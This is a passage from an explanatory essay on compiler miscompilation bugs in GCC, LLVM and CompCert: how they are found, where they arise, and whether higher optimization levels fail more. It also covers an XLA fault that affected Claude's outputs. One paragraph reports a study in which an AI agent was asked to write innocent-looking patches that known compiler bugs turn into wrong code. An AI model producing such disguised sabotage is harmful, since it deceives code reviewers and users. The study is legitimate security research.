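- In all other cases, the new function must return the same value and must not trigger immediate undefined behavior.

The rule is one-directional because an optimizer may remove undefined behavior but must not add any.

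One of their examples shows what a proof adds to testing. For unsigned whole numbers, dividing x by y, rounding down and multiplying by y never gives more than x, so a compiler may replace a check that the result is at most x with "true". With 32-bit numbers, there are 2⁶⁴ pairs of x and y. Testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 585 years, but one proof covers every pair. Finding the proof can still be difficult. Alive2 converts arithmetic into a huge formula about individual bits, and it had not finished this case after two hours. It also has to check each number size separately, and it checks loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions.

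Liao and colleagues built a system called Trivet that proved the same case in 339 seconds. Trivet uses Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. An ordinary program states the theorem, proves the routine cases and leaves gaps where the argument depends on the particular rewrite. Trivet then asks a language model, GPT-5.5, to fill the gaps and, at the same time, to look for a counterexample in case the rewrite is wrong. Lean checks every proof, and Trivet confirms that the model has left no gaps and added no assumptions. Trivet also confirms that the theorem is unchanged, because the model could otherwise succeed by proving an easier one.

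In tests, Trivet proved all 74 correct rewrites and refuted 73 of the 74 incorrect ones. The remaining incorrect rewrite replaced a loop that adds x to a total n times with the product x × n. This is right for ordinary numbers, but if n is 0 and x is poison, the loop returns 0 and the product is poison. Trivet did not find that counterexample in its five attempts, so it left the case undecided rather than accepting the rewrite.

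Alive2 could be compared directly with Trivet on 30 of the correct rewrites, and it proved 20 of them within two hours. The comparison favors Trivet because Liao and colleagues deliberately made half of the 30 hard for Alive2's approach. On the easier half, Alive2 took less than a second per rewrite, while Trivet typically took almost eight minutes.

A proof covers only what has been modeled. Trivet handles integer instructions and a narrow class of loops, but not memory operations or floating-point arithmetic. Yang and colleagues saw the same limit when they tested CompCert, the verified C compiler. They found six bugs in a part of its front end that the proof did not cover. CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor also omitted the size limit on one field of an instruction, so the compiler could put a number there that did not fit. The assembler, a separate program that turns the instructions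 into binary code, caught the error. They found no wrong-code bugs in the verified optimizer after about six years of processor time.

### How the methods shape the record

Most of the bugs that Yang and colleagues reported to GCC were in the middle end, which is also the part they designed Csmith to test. They hand-tuned 80 probabilities so that its programs contained a good mix of loops, arithmetic and pointer operations, and added patterns that they believed compilers were likely to get wrong. Csmith programs had no floating-point numbers, strings, recursion or dynamically allocated memory, so they could not reveal bugs that require those features. Orion has many of the same gaps, since 191 of its 195 reports began with Csmith programs. It also misses any bug that affects the original program and its shortened versions in the same way.

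A simpler method compiles a program with one compiler at several optimization levels and compares the outputs. It misses bugs that give the same wrong result at every level, such as the GCC bug that made 1 greater than 255, so it makes optimization look worse than it is. In *An Empirical Comparison of Compiler Testing Techniques*, Chen, Hu and colleagues ran this method, comparison across compilers, and Orion's method for 90 hours each on the same sequence of random programs. Comparing levels worked best for bugs related to optimization, and comparing compilers worked best for the rest. This result is partly true by definition, because they counted a bug as related to optimization if comparing levels could detect it.

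Counting bugs is also harder than counting failures, because one bug can make a thousand programs fail. Chen and colleagues searched the compiler's history for the change that made each failing program work. If the same change made two programs work, they counted one bug. Earlier studies often reported only the share of programs that failed, and a single common bug can dominate that figure.

New kinds of test programs keep exposing compiler bugs, and nobody knows how many remain. In *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing*, Ni and Li (2025) had a language model rewrite functions from 146 open-source projects as small, self-contained pieces of code. Their tool, LegoFuzz, tests the pieces for undefined behavior and joins the valid ones into programs of up to tens of thousands of lines. It found 66 bugs in GCC and LLVM, 30 of them miscompilations, even though researchers had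 already tested both compilers heavily for more than a decade.

### Whether the bugs affect real software

Random programs contain strange code, so the bugs they expose might never affect anyone. Marcozzi and colleagues tested this using 45 miscompilation bugs that LLVM's developers had already fixed and 309 Debian Linux packages, which contained over 10 million lines of C and C++. For each bug, they built every package with the compiler from just before the fix and again with the compiler from just after it. Where the two compiled programs differed, they ran the package's tests on both.

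| Who or what found the bugs | Bugs | Bugs that changed at least one package | Share of package builds changed | Test failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing tools, including Csmith and Orion | 27 | 12 | 6% | 1 |
| Users compiling their own software | 10 | 2 | 2% | 1 |
| Alive | 8 | 2 | 7% | 0 |

The changes were usually tiny. The bugs found by random testing altered about 0.2% of the compiled functions, and one bug in loop unrolling accounted for most of those. Many of the differences were harmless, because LLVM's developers often fix a bug by turning off an optimization more widely than necessary, which changes code that had been correct.

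One of the two failures was in zsh, a program for typing commands. To mark where a loop should stop, zsh temporarily replaces a colon with an end-of-text character, then restores the colon if the loop meets an unexpected letter. The compiler moved the restoring step before the loop, so the loop ran past its stopping point and zsh reported an error. The other failure was in the database LevelDB, where a function could return a folder's path instead of a file's. Marcozzi and colleagues tested the database SQLite separately because its tests are unusually thorough. They found one failure, which was in SQLite's testing code rather than the database itself.

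These results probably understate the problem somewhat. In the 39 packages where the researchers could measure it, the tests typically ran about half of the code, and they could not carry out 13% of the test runs for bugs found by random testing. The study also left out bugs that appear only above -O2, Debian's usual level, so it does not measure how much damage -O3 does. Some bugs found by random testing are known to have reached users. Yang and colleagues counted eight miscompilations they had reported that application developers later ran into independently. Le and colleagues reported a bug that turned out to make GCC miscompile the video player MPlayer.

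Marcozzi and colleagues suggest that a mature compiler's users have already run into most of the bugs that common code triggers, leaving mainly rare cases. If so, the number of recorded bugs is a poor guide to how often optimization changes what real programs do.

Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson (2026) reached a similar result in *Proving the Wrong Program*, with newer compilers and a different kind of software. They studied zero-knowledge virtual machines, which produce a cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly. The proof covers the compiled program, so a compiler bug can lead to a valid proof of a wrong result. For each of 48 known bugs in LLVM and the Rust compiler, they built 13 programs from 10 popular projects, once with the fix and once without it.

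Of the 624 combinations, 552 could be built. In 447 of these, the two compiled programs were identical byte for byte, so the bug had no effect on any input. In nine more, only the layout differed. In the remaining 96, the code differed, but both versions gave the same output on every input the researchers tried. The evidence for these 96 is weaker because the number of inputs tried ranged from 83 for one program to only one for another.

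## Which compiler transformations changed what programs do

Yang and colleagues explain the bugs they found with a simple model in which most optimizations have three steps. An analysis collects facts about the program, a safety check uses those facts to determine whether a rewrite would preserve the program's meaning, and a transformation carries out the rewrite. An error in any step can change what the program does. The most common root cause they found was an incorrect safety check.

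### Checks that let the wrong case through

Division is slow on most processors, so compilers avoid it where they can. If a program tests whether x divided by one constant differs from another, GCC can replace

(x / c1) != c2

with

(x − c1 × c2) > (c1 − 1)

and treat both sides of the new comparison as unsigned numbers. Take c1 = 10 and c2 = 3. Integer division discards the remainder, so x / 10 equals 3 exactly when x is between 30 and 39. The new test is x − 30 > 9:

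| x | x / 10 | Original test | x − 30, read as unsigned | New test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2 | true | 4,294,967,295 | true |
| 30 | 3 | false | 0 | false |
| 39 | 3 | false | 9 | false |
| 40 | 4 | true | 10 | true |

The first row shows why the comparison has to be unsigned. The processor stores −1 with the same bits as the largest unsigned 32-bit number, so subtracting 30 from a smaller number gives a huge unsigned value. A single comparison then covers both ends of the range.

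The formula fails for some pairs of constants. If x is signed and c2 is 0, x / 10 equals 0 for every x from −9 to 9, because integer division in C rounds toward zero. The formula would cover only 0 to 9 and give the wrong answer for −5. Negative constants also need different limits.

The compiler must also check that both ends of the range, c1 × c2 and c1 × c2 + (c1 − 1), fit in the integer type. If c1 is a billion and c2 is 10, the range starts at ten billion, which is too large for a 32-bit integer. The quotient can then never be 10, so the compiler can replace the whole test with "true". (Yang and colleagues give the result as 0, or false, apparently by mistake.)

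GCC's check wrongly reported an overflow for some constants. In the program that exposed the bug, GCC replaced (x / −1) != 1 with 0 (false). Dividing by −1 only changes the sign of x, so the test should be true for almost every value of x, including 0.

LLVM had a similar bug in a rule for combining two comparisons. The test (x == c1) || (x < c2), where || means "or", can be shortened to x < c2 whenever c1 is less than c2, because any x equal to c1 is then below c2. When c1 was 0 and c2 was −3, the safety check compared them as unsigned numbers, so −3 became 4,294,967,293 and 0 was treated as smaller. LLVM therefore shortened (x == 0) || (x < −3) to x < −3, which changed the result from true to false when x is 0.

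Another LLVM rule simplifies the test (x | c1) == c2, where | keeps every 1 bit from either number. If c1 is 4 (binary 100) and c2 is 3 (binary 011), the left side always has a 1 where c2 has a 0, so the compiler can replace the test with "false". Because of a logic error in the rule's check, LLVM could also do this when c1 was not a constant and its bits were unknown during compilation.

### Wrong facts and wrong rewrites

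A safety check can work properly and still approve a bad rewrite if the analysis gives it a false fact. This function is a simplified version of one that GCC miscompiled:

```
static int total;
static int *a = &total;
static int *b = &total;

int f(void) {
    total = 1;
    *a = 0;
    *a = *b;
    return total;
}
```

Both pointers refer to `total`. The function sets `total` to 1, then to 0, then copies it onto itself, so the function should return 0. The code GCC generated for the original function returned 1.

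The analysis had wrongly classed the memory behind the second pointer as read-only. A program can't write to read-only memory, so GCC inferred that the two pointers referred to different places. If they had, nothing would have read the 0 before the next line overwrote it, and deleting `*a = 0` would have been correct. A later pass that removes unneeded stores did delete it, so the next line copied 1 instead of 0.

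In another GCC bug, inlining a function call was safe, but GCC did it incorrectly. An unsigned char is an 8-bit number from 0 to 255. When a C program passes one to a function that expects an ordinary 32-bit integer, the compiler has to fill the extra bits with zeros to keep the value the same. While inlining such a call, GCC filled them with copies of the top bit, which is the rule for signed numbers. This made all values from 128 to 255 negative. For example, the function would have received 200, which is 11001000 in binary, as −56.

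### Facts about distant code

The division rule needs only two constants and the type of x, which all appear in the expression. Deleting a store is harder to justify, because the compiler has to determine what other pointers might refer to and whether anything reads the value before it is overwritten. Many of the more aggressive optimizations depend on such facts.

Narrowing is one example. The C statement `y |= 255` sets the lowest eight bits of y to 1. A compiler for x86 processors can do this by writing a single byte of ones instead of reading all of y, changing it and writing it back. Yang and colleagues found that LLVM attempted a similar rewrite even when another store had changed the same object first, because its safety check missed that store.

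LLVM's scalar evolution analysis works out how variables change as a loop runs and how many times the loop can repeat. One test program counted x from 0 up to 5 in a loop containing a `break` statement that could never run. The `break` caused the analysis to wrongly calculate that x would be 1 when the loop ended.

A compiler can also record a true fact about a program and keep it after a transformation makes it false. One GCC bug affected a loop that started with y equal to 1. The loop should have set y to 4 through a pointer and then added 7, ending with y equal to 11. GCC moved a calculation in front of the loop but kept a fact about y that the move had made false, so the compiled program left 8 in y.

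The same thing can happen between passes. *Isolating Compiler Bugs through Compilation Steps Analysis* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an LLVM bug that began in loop unrolling, which copies a loop's body several times so that the loop repeats less often. The pass left the program correct but did not discard the results that scalar evolution had saved about the old loop. A later pass, which simplifies loop counters, used those results and produced wrong code. A developer looking for the first pass to produce wrong code would have found the loop-counter pass, although the mistake was in loop unrolling.

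To trace such bugs, Liu and colleagues built a tool that skips one compilation step at a time and treats a step as a cause if the failure disappears without it. They applied it to a short program that printed 1 at -O0 and −1 at -O1. LLVM took 107 steps to compile the program, and the tool identified three as causes: instruction combining, loop-invariant code motion and a pass that simplifies branches. The error was in the branch-simplifying pass, which treated two reads of a memory location as interchangeable although the program might have overwritten the location between them.

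The pressure explanation can work through interactions like these, without any search for loopholes. A sequence of 107 steps contains 5,671 pairs in which the later step could rely on a wrong fact from the earlier one. Doubling the number of steps would roughly quadruple the number of pairs. Most pairs share no facts, so the count cannot be used to predict the number of bugs. But adding passes can add failures even if each new pass is as reliable on its own as the existing ones.

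Some small, local rewrites also cause errors later in compilation, because LLVM attaches guarantees to instructions and later passes rely on them. In the multiplication bug that Alive found, the replacement shift kept a guarantee that it would never overflow, which was no longer true. Tan and colleagues describe a more recent case, in which LLVM's instruction combiner rewrote a negation but kept a guarantee that it would not overflow. Signed 8-bit numbers run from −128 to 127, so negating −128 gives 128, which does not fit and wraps back to −128. In one affected program, a comparison gave the wrong answer for only one of the 256 possible values, −128.

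Another recent bug involved address comparisons in LLVM. If a program computes two addresses from the same starting point, LLVM can compare their distances from that point instead. This fails when a distance is so large that the address wraps around, just as a clock's hour hand is in the same place after one hour and after thirteen. LLVM records when wrapping is impossible, but its instruction combiner compared the distances even without that record. It could therefore report two equal addresses as different.

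Tan and colleagues also explain a fault in loop-invariant code motion. When a loop keeps reading and writing one memory location, this pass can hold the value in a register and write it back once, after the loop. In the faulty case, a store inside the loop ran only under some condition and had an annotation saying which other memory operations it could not overlap with. Such annotations are reliable only for stores that run, but LLVM relied on this one anyway. If the condition was never true, the write after the loop could replace a newer value with an old one.

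### Where the bugs were

Yang and colleagues sorted the bugs they had reported to GCC and LLVM by the part of the compiler that developers changed to fix them:

| Compiler | Bugs reported | In the middle end | In the back end | In the front end | Part not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCC | 79 | 49 | 17 | 0 | 13 |
| LLVM | 202 | 75 | 74 | 10 | 43 |

The middle end accounts for 62% of the GCC bugs and 37% of the LLVM bugs that Csmith found, partly because Csmith focuses on the middle end. "Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" attributes many of LLVM's front-end and back-end bugs to LLVM being the younger compiler.

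About two-thirds of the bugs in these totals are crashes rather than wrong code, and separating the two changes which passes look worst. In LLVM, the middle end's instruction combiner had the most wrong-code bugs, with nine out of 66, followed by a similar file in the back end with five. The file that merges registers had ten crashes but only one wrong-code bug, and loop-invariant code motion had five crashes and no wrong-code bugs. In GCC, constant folding, which simplifies expressions at compile time, had the most bugs overall and three of the 29 wrong-code bugs.

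No single pass caused most of the wrong-code bugs. About 70% of those in LLVM were outside its ten buggiest files. The instruction combiner is also a large collection of separate rewrites, so its high bug count does not mean that each rewrite is unusually risky. *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers* (2018), a survey of where compiler research might go next, offers another explanation for the high count, which is that people seem to find small rewrites of this kind hard to reason about. The survey lists missed corner cases among the main causes of compiler bugs.

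Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *An empirical study of optimization bugs in GCC and LLVM*, found that loop optimizations as a group were more prone to bugs than other optimizations in both compilers. The compiler researcher Livinskii quotes this finding and points to the amount of intricate code involved. LLVM's most elaborate loop optimizer contains 24,700 lines of C++ and relies on another 175,000 lines of outside code. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Compiler Optimization Testing Based on Optimization-Guided Equivalence Transformations*, cite existing studies of GCC and LLVM as evidence that the optimization phase is more error-prone than the other parts of a compiler.

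LLVM's developers are still fixing miscompilations regularly. Tan and colleagues counted 124 that they fixed between July 24, 2024 and September 22, 2026, leaving out those in versions too old for the software under study. That is a little over one a week. They do not break down all 124 by pass, but they do for 33 that they could reproduce on a zero-knowledge virtual machine:

| LLVM component | Bugs |
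|---|---|
| Instruction combining | 10 |
| Scalar evolution | 5 |
| Constraint elimination, which removes comparisons that earlier conditions have already settled | 3 |
| Loop-invariant code motion | 2 |
| Value tracking, which works out what a value can be from how the program computed it | 2 |
| Eleven other components | 1 each |

The 33 bugs are not a random sample. An AI agent first had to write a Rust program that triggered each bug, and it succeeded for 60 of the 124. The bug then had to appear on a simple virtual processor without vector or floating-point instructions. This removed, for example, bugs specific to x86 processors and some that appear only when the compiler processes several numbers at once. Even so, the instruction combiner leads this list, as it did the one from 2011. Most of the other named components in the table collect or use facts about code elsewhere in the program,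 so local corner cases and facts about distant code both remain common sources of error.

### A compiler fault in an AI product

Compilers also produce the code that runs AI models, so a compiler bug can change a model's answers without any change in training. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described such a case in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025). One of the three issues involved XLA, a compiler that translates machine-learning calculations into code for particular chips, including the Google TPUs that served some Claude users.

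A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and then selecting one. Claude computed these probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the part of the TPU that handles such calculations works natively in 32 bits. The XLA compiler can therefore save time by running some operations in 32 bits, and a setting that allows this is on by default. As a result, operations that should have identified the same token as most probable ran at different precisions and sometimes identified different ones. The most probable token could then be excluded from selection.

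A made-up example shows how extra precision can do this. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.3015, which the 16-bit format rounds to about 0.3008. If one operation records the highest probability as 0.3015 and another keeps only tokens whose rounded probability is at least that high, the second operation rejects the most likely token. Each calculation is accurate enough on its own, but the comparison fails because the two values have different precision.

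In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU code occasionally dropped the most probable token, and added a workaround. In August 2025, engineers rewrote the code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround. The workaround had been masking a separate fault in a fast, approximate operation for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether the fault appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed that the fault had affected Claude Haiku 3.5, one of its smaller models.

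The first problem doesn't fit well under miscompilation, because the setting explicitly allowed XLA to change the precision. The second is a clearer case. The setting and the faulty operation were both meant to save time. Anthropic fixed the problems by using the exact operation and doing more of the work in 32 bits, which was slightly less efficient. Its evaluations had not detected the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anyone who saw only the odd answers could easily have blamed the model's training.

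### Why the mistakes tend to save work

In most of the GCC and LLVM examples, the wrong code did less work than correct code would have, skipping a division, a comparison or a store. Optimizing for speed could explain this pattern, but the way researchers find miscompilations would also produce it.

If a safety check is too strict, the compiler misses a safe optimization and the program runs correctly but more slowly. A check that is too lax allows an unsafe change, which may make the program give wrong answers. Comparing outputs reveals only the lax checks, so a list of miscompilations will be full of them even if developers make both mistakes equally often. Missed optimizations have their own line of research, and Wu and colleagues observe that most work on testing compiler optimizations has concentrated on them.

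The bugs look like ordinary programming mistakes. One developer compared signed numbers as if they were unsigned, and another forgot to check that a value was constant. The bug that turned 200 into −56 saved no obvious work. GCC and LLVM apply rules that people wrote. They don't normally run different versions of the compiled program and keep the fastest, so a rule that produces wrong code isn't rewarded for the time it saves.

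The demand for speed still affects the people who write the rules. *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers* lists several causes of compiler bugs, including obscure corners of language standards, poorly documented requirements inside the compiler and constant changes to its code, some of which are made to improve optimizations. Compilers' intermediate representations have also acquired complicated rules about undefined behavior to support aggressive optimization. Developers often misapply these rules and have rarely written them down in full. Pressure for faster programs has therefore made the developers' task more difficult, so it is hard to attribute the resulting bugs to pressure or difficulty alone.

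CompCert is the best evidence that missing checks matter too. Yang and colleagues found middle-end bugs in every compiler they tested except CompCert. They credit the proof system used to build its verified optimizer, in which every safety check is explicit and verified by a machine. CompCert attempts fewer optimizations than GCC or LLVM, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the proofs, but it does show that a compiler can rewrite programs for speed without the mistakes that were common in the others.

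## Whether compilers fail more at higher optimization levels

More compiler bugs appear at higher optimization levels. Le and colleagues recorded which levels triggered the 147 confirmed bugs that Orion, their code-deleting test tool, found in GCC and LLVM:

| Compiler | Confirmed bugs | At -O1 | At -Os | At -O2 | At -O3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCC | 79 | 21 | 33 | 41 | 70 |
| LLVM | 68 | 15 | 29 | 36 | 62 |

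A bug counts once at every level where it appears, so the counts in each row add up to more than the row's total. GCC had more than three times as many bugs at -O3 as at -O1, and LLVM had four times as many. The counts include crashes and extremely slow compilations as well as wrong code.

Le and colleagues also tested -O0, but their chart leaves it out. Yang and colleagues counted the bugs from their own earlier campaign that appear with optimization turned off:

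| Compiler | Wrong-code bugs | Of these, at -O0 | Crash bugs | Of these, at -O0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCC | 29 | 2 | 50 | 2 |
| LLVM | 66 | 9 | 136 | 10 |

That is 4 of 79 bugs for GCC and 19 of 202 for LLVM. Both campaigns ended with 79 GCC bugs, but they are different bugs. Turning off optimization would have avoided 84 of the 95 wrong-code bugs.

Programmers do turn off optimization to avoid compiler bugs. Yang and colleagues quote an industry author, Wolfe, who wrote that software vendors with complex programs usually have to turn off the optimizer for one or two files, whichever compiler they use. Bugs at -O0 are especially troublesome because turning off the optimizer doesn't avoid them. Tan and colleagues explain that real projects on zero-knowledge virtual machines have to optimize, because proving a program's execution takes more computation the more instructions it runs.

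### Nested levels

Because each level mostly adds passes to the one below, a bug in a pass that runs at -O1 will usually appear at -O2 and -O3 as well, as Le and colleagues observed. Bug counts therefore almost inevitably rise with the optimization level. If a compiler runs 10 passes at -O1, 20 at -O2 and 30 at -O3, and every pass contains exactly one bug, the counts will be 10, 20 and 30, even though no pass is riskier than any other.

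The rise still matters to users, because compiling at -O3 exposes them to nearly all the known bugs, compared with about a quarter at -O1. For ordinary software the difference may be small, since most of these bugs occur only when compiling unusual code.

Compiler bugs matter more if someone is looking for one to exploit, and a compiler with more bugs gives such an attacker more to choose from. Tan and colleagues asked an AI agent to write patches that looked like ordinary improvements and were correct as source code, but that a compiler with a known bug would translate wrongly. The agent succeeded in 12 of the 366 combinations of project and bug it tried, covering 11 of the 20 projects, at a median cost of about $40 per project.

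Whether stronger optimization is riskier in itself depends on how many bugs each level adds relative to how much optimization it adds. Going from -O1 to -O2 added 20 bugs in GCC and 21 in LLVM, while going from -O2 to -O3 added 29 in GCC and 26 in LLVM. Dividing GCC's bug counts by the number of settings its current manual lists for each step gives about 0.4 bugs per setting at each of the lower steps and 2.2 at the step to -O3.

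This suggests that the optimizations specific to -O3 are more error-prone, but the calculation is crude. The manual is newer than the bugs, and GCC's developers sometimes move settings between levels. Settings may also control very different amounts of code, from a few lines to an elaborate loop optimizer. Dividing by the amount of code each level runs would be fairer, but Le and colleagues don't report that figure.

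Two of their GCC examples are bugs that appeared only at -O3. One involves predictive commoning, which saves values that a loop has already read so that later iterations can reuse them. GCC computed a wrong offset, and the compiled program crashed when it tried to read memory far from the right place. The other involves vectorization, which processes several array elements with one instruction. GCC produced a program that printed the wrong output, but the error disappeared when the testers kept -O3 and switched off vectorization, so the rest of -O3 was harmless for that program.

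Less use may also explain some of the excess at -O3. Debian normally builds its packages at -O2, so mistakes in passes that run only at -O3 have had less chance to cause failures that people report. Le and colleagues give a similar explanation for bugs that appear at only one level. Most of these were at -Os, which they note is used less than the other levels.

Those bugs are also exceptions to the nesting. Nine of the GCC bugs and six of the LLVM bugs do not appear at -O3. In one case, a fault in LLVM's inliner made a program print 0 instead of 1 at -Os. A higher level can fail to trigger such a bug because its other passes change the code before it reaches the faulty step, or because the compiler makes different inlining choices.

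### Optimization that the level does not measure

A program compiled at -O0 can still receive a good deal of optimization through link-time optimization, in which the compiler saves its intermediate representation of each source file and optimizes the whole program when it links the files. Le, Sun and Su (2015), in *Randomized Stress-Testing of Link-Time Optimizers*, tested these optimizers by splitting random programs into separate files and giving each file a random optimization level. They reported 37 bugs in GCC and LLVM, 28 of them miscompilations, though developers had confirmed only 21 of the 37 by publication.

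In one of these cases, LLVM turned a program that should have finished into an endless loop. The testers had set every step to -O0 but switched on link-time optimization. Without link-time optimization, LLVM compiled the program correctly. Another program printed the wrong number at -O0 and -O1, the reverse of the usual pattern.

One GCC bug arose from mixing optimization levels. One file contained a loop that counted upward in an 8-bit variable and stopped when the value wrapped around to a negative number. The testers compiled that file at -O0, where GCC allows for wrapping, then linked the program at -Os, where GCC assumes that signed numbers never overflow. Under that assumption the count could never become negative, so GCC removed the loop's only exit. GCC's developers have since fixed the bug.

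Two programs compiled at -O0 may have gone through very different amounts of rewriting, so an experiment that compares optimization levels should at least keep link-time optimization fixed.

### Where testers looked

Orion compiled every modified program at all five levels, for both 32-bit and 64-bit processors, so unequal testing does not explain the rise from -O1 to -O3.

The choice of test programs is a bigger problem. Le and colleagues delete code that never runs because this changes what the optimizer sees, and the deletions have little reason to upset the part of the compiler that reads C. The GCC bugs they found reflect this:

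| GCC component | Confirmed bugs |
|---|---|
| Optimization of the high-level tree representation | 46 |
| Optimization of the lower-level representation | 20 |
| General middle end | 8 |
| Code for particular processors | 3 |
| C front end | 2 |

Optimizer bugs usually appear only when the optimizer is running, so a tool that concentrates on them will find few bugs at -O0. Some tools have an even narrower target. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr rebuilt a random program generator to stress loop optimizers and found 122 bugs across several compilers (*Fuzzing Loop Optimizations in Compilers for C++ and Data-Parallel Languages*). This shows that loop optimizers contain many bugs, but not that they contain more than the parts the generator was not built to test.

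More recent testing gives mixed evidence about which optimizations cause the most bugs. Ni and Li also compiled every program at -O0, -O1, -Os, -O2 and -O3, but sorted their bugs by component instead of by level. In LLVM, 27 of the 41 bugs in their breakdown were in loop transformations or vectorization, which fits the idea that extensive restructuring is risky. But in GCC, the largest group, with 8 of 23 bugs, was peephole optimizations, which are among the smallest and most local changes an optimizer makes.

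### Complexity without optimization

Bug trackers collect reports from everyone who uses a compiler, so they avoid some of the bias of a tool built to test optimizers. *Toward Understanding Compiler Bugs in GCC and LLVM* (Sun, Le and colleagues, 2016) analyzed 39,890 bugs fixed in GCC between 1999 and 2015 and 12,842 fixed in LLVM between 2003 and 2015.

The component with the most bugs in GCC was the C++ front end, which reads and checks C++ programs but does not optimize them. It accounted for about 22% of the bugs, nearly twice as many as the next component, which generates code for particular processors. The file with the most bugs, 817, handles C++ templates, which let programmers write one piece of code for many types of data. Eight of GCC's ten buggiest files belong to the C++ or Fortran front ends. Only one of the ten, a file with 386 bugs that simplifies constant expressions, is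 mainly concerned with optimization. In LLVM, nine of the ten buggiest files are in the front end.

Sun and colleagues suggest that C++ has so many bugs because it has many more features than other languages and supports several programming styles. This is good evidence for the difficulty explanation, that intricate code has more bugs whether or not it makes programs faster.

The totals are not failure rates, though, because they depend on how many people use a component, how much code it contains and how often its language changes. The data also include 1,858 requests for improvements to GCC, which are not bugs in the usual sense. Sun and colleagues add that their results may not apply to just-in-time compilers, which compile a program while it runs, as web browsers do with JavaScript.

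The parts of a compiler can also rank differently by total bugs than by silent miscompilations. A compiler could have most of its bugs in the front end but most of its miscompilations in the optimizer. Front-end bugs often make the compiler reject a correct program, accept an incorrect one or crash, and the programmer can see most of these failures during compilation. An optimizer rewrites working code, so when it makes a mistake, the resulting program usually still runs.

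GCC's priority labels support the same conclusion. Developers gave their highest priority to 6% of all the bugs Sun and colleagues studied, but to 30% of those in interprocedural analysis, which optimizes across function boundaries. Several other optimization components also ranked near the top, though the second-ranked component, at 14%, was GCC's tool for measuring which parts of a program run, which is not an optimizer. Priority is only a rough stand-in for silent failure, since developers also consider how many users a bug affects and how much time they have.

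In the same study, the median fix changed 10 lines in GCC and 11 in LLVM, and more than half of the fixes changed a single function. Sun and colleagues conclude that even an optimizer bug usually comes from one pass, rather than from passes interfering with one another. If so, adding passes should add bugs roughly in proportion, whereas interactions between pairs of passes could make the number of bugs grow faster.

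But a small fix does not prove that a bug involved only one pass. In the LLVM loop unrolling case, the unrolling pass mistakenly left outdated facts in place, and the failure appeared only when a later pass used them. Developers could have fixed this with a few lines in the unrolling code, and the bug would then look local in the records even though the failure required both passes.

### Harder programs at the same levels

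Ni and Li's experiments come close to varying difficulty while keeping optimization levels fixed. They collected more than 550,000 small functions, averaging about 30 lines and three branches each. Testing GCC and LLVM on individual functions from this collection revealed no bugs. All 66 bugs they found came from larger programs they built by joining such functions. They attribute the difference to interactions between program features, which short, isolated functions do not contain.

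A few lines of code can be enough to trigger a compiler bug if they contain the right combination. Sun and colleagues found that the test cases in GCC's suite that developers had linked to past bugs averaged 32 lines. Testers often produce such short programs by cutting down much larger ones, which are useful mainly because they contain many combinations.

In the experiment, GCC and LLVM compiled the simple functions correctly at -O3 but failed on more complicated code, so strong optimization alone was not enough to cause failures. The experiment does not completely separate difficulty from optimization pressure, because an optimizer has more to rewrite in a program full of connected functions.

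### Failure rates across versions

Another way to vary optimization is to compare older and newer versions of the same compiler, since developers keep adding to their optimizers. Yang and colleagues ran their million random programs through 11 versions of GCC and 10 of LLVM, and published the results by version rather than by level. Converted from percentages, the numbers of programs per million that gave wrong results were:

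| GCC version | Wrong results per million | LLVM version | Wrong results per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 416 | 1.9 | 2,058 |
| 3.1 | 147 | 2.0 | 1,667 |
| 3.2 | 133 | 2.1 | 1,257 |
| 3.3 | 62 | 2.2 | 1,661 |
| 3.4 | 127 | 2.3 | 9,414 |
| 4.0 | 178 | 2.4 | 75,420 |
| 4.1 | 426 | 2.5 | 1,847 |
| 4.2 | 379 | 2.6 | 2,491 |
| 4.3 | 378 | 2.7 | 300 |
| 4.4 | 103 | 2.8 | 2 |
| 4.5 | 54 | | |

(Versions in the same row did not necessarily come out at the same time.)

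Both compilers ended with fewer errors than they started with, and their crash rates fell at least a thousandfold. Error rates should have risen if more optimization reliably meant more errors. The decline was not steady, however. Yang and colleagues attribute a jump in GCC's crashes to a major change in the compiler's internals in version 4.0. Wrong results also became more common around that time, and by version 4.1 they were nearly seven times as frequent as in 3.3. In LLVM, the rate of wrong results rose 45-fold between versions 2.2 and 2.4, then fell 41-fold in the next version.

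Such jumps would have been very hard to forecast from the amount of optimization. They may reflect only a few bugs, since the figures count failing programs, and Yang and colleagues could not automatically determine how many separate bugs caused the failures.

The low rates at the end also need some caution because, while the researchers were measuring the compilers with Csmith, they reported the bugs it found and developers fixed them. The rate of two in a million for LLVM 2.8 therefore shows that developers had removed nearly all the bugs that Csmith's programs commonly triggered, but it is weaker evidence about other programs. A few years later, Orion found 49 wrong-code bugs in LLVM, mostly by modifying programs that Csmith had generated.

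Orion's results by version seem to show the opposite trend, but they are not evidence that GCC was rapidly getting worse. Of the 79 GCC bugs, one affected version 4.4, 34 affected version 4.8 and 77 affected the newest development version. Le and colleagues searched only the development version, then checked whether each bug was also in older releases. Their results therefore could not include a bug that developers had introduced in version 4.4 and already fixed.

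Ni and Li traced one GCC miscompilation to code that had been in the compiler since at least 2006, almost two decades before they found the bug. Its late discovery is not evidence about whether recent optimizers are more dangerous than old ones.

### A verified optimizer

Testing reduced the error rates of GCC and LLVM, while CompCert's developers proved that each of its optimizations is correct. Yang and colleagues tested CompCert for roughly six years of processor time and found no wrong code from its verified optimizer. This was a very thorough test. By comparison, their million-program experiment used at most 2.3 years of processor time for all 21 versions of GCC and LLVM, running on 20 four-core machines for about a week and a half. Le and colleagues later tested CompCert less intensively with Orion and also found nothing wrong in its verified parts.

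The errors that testers did find show where the proofs stopped. One was in a function that returned the result of this comparison:

```
-1 <= (1 && x)
```

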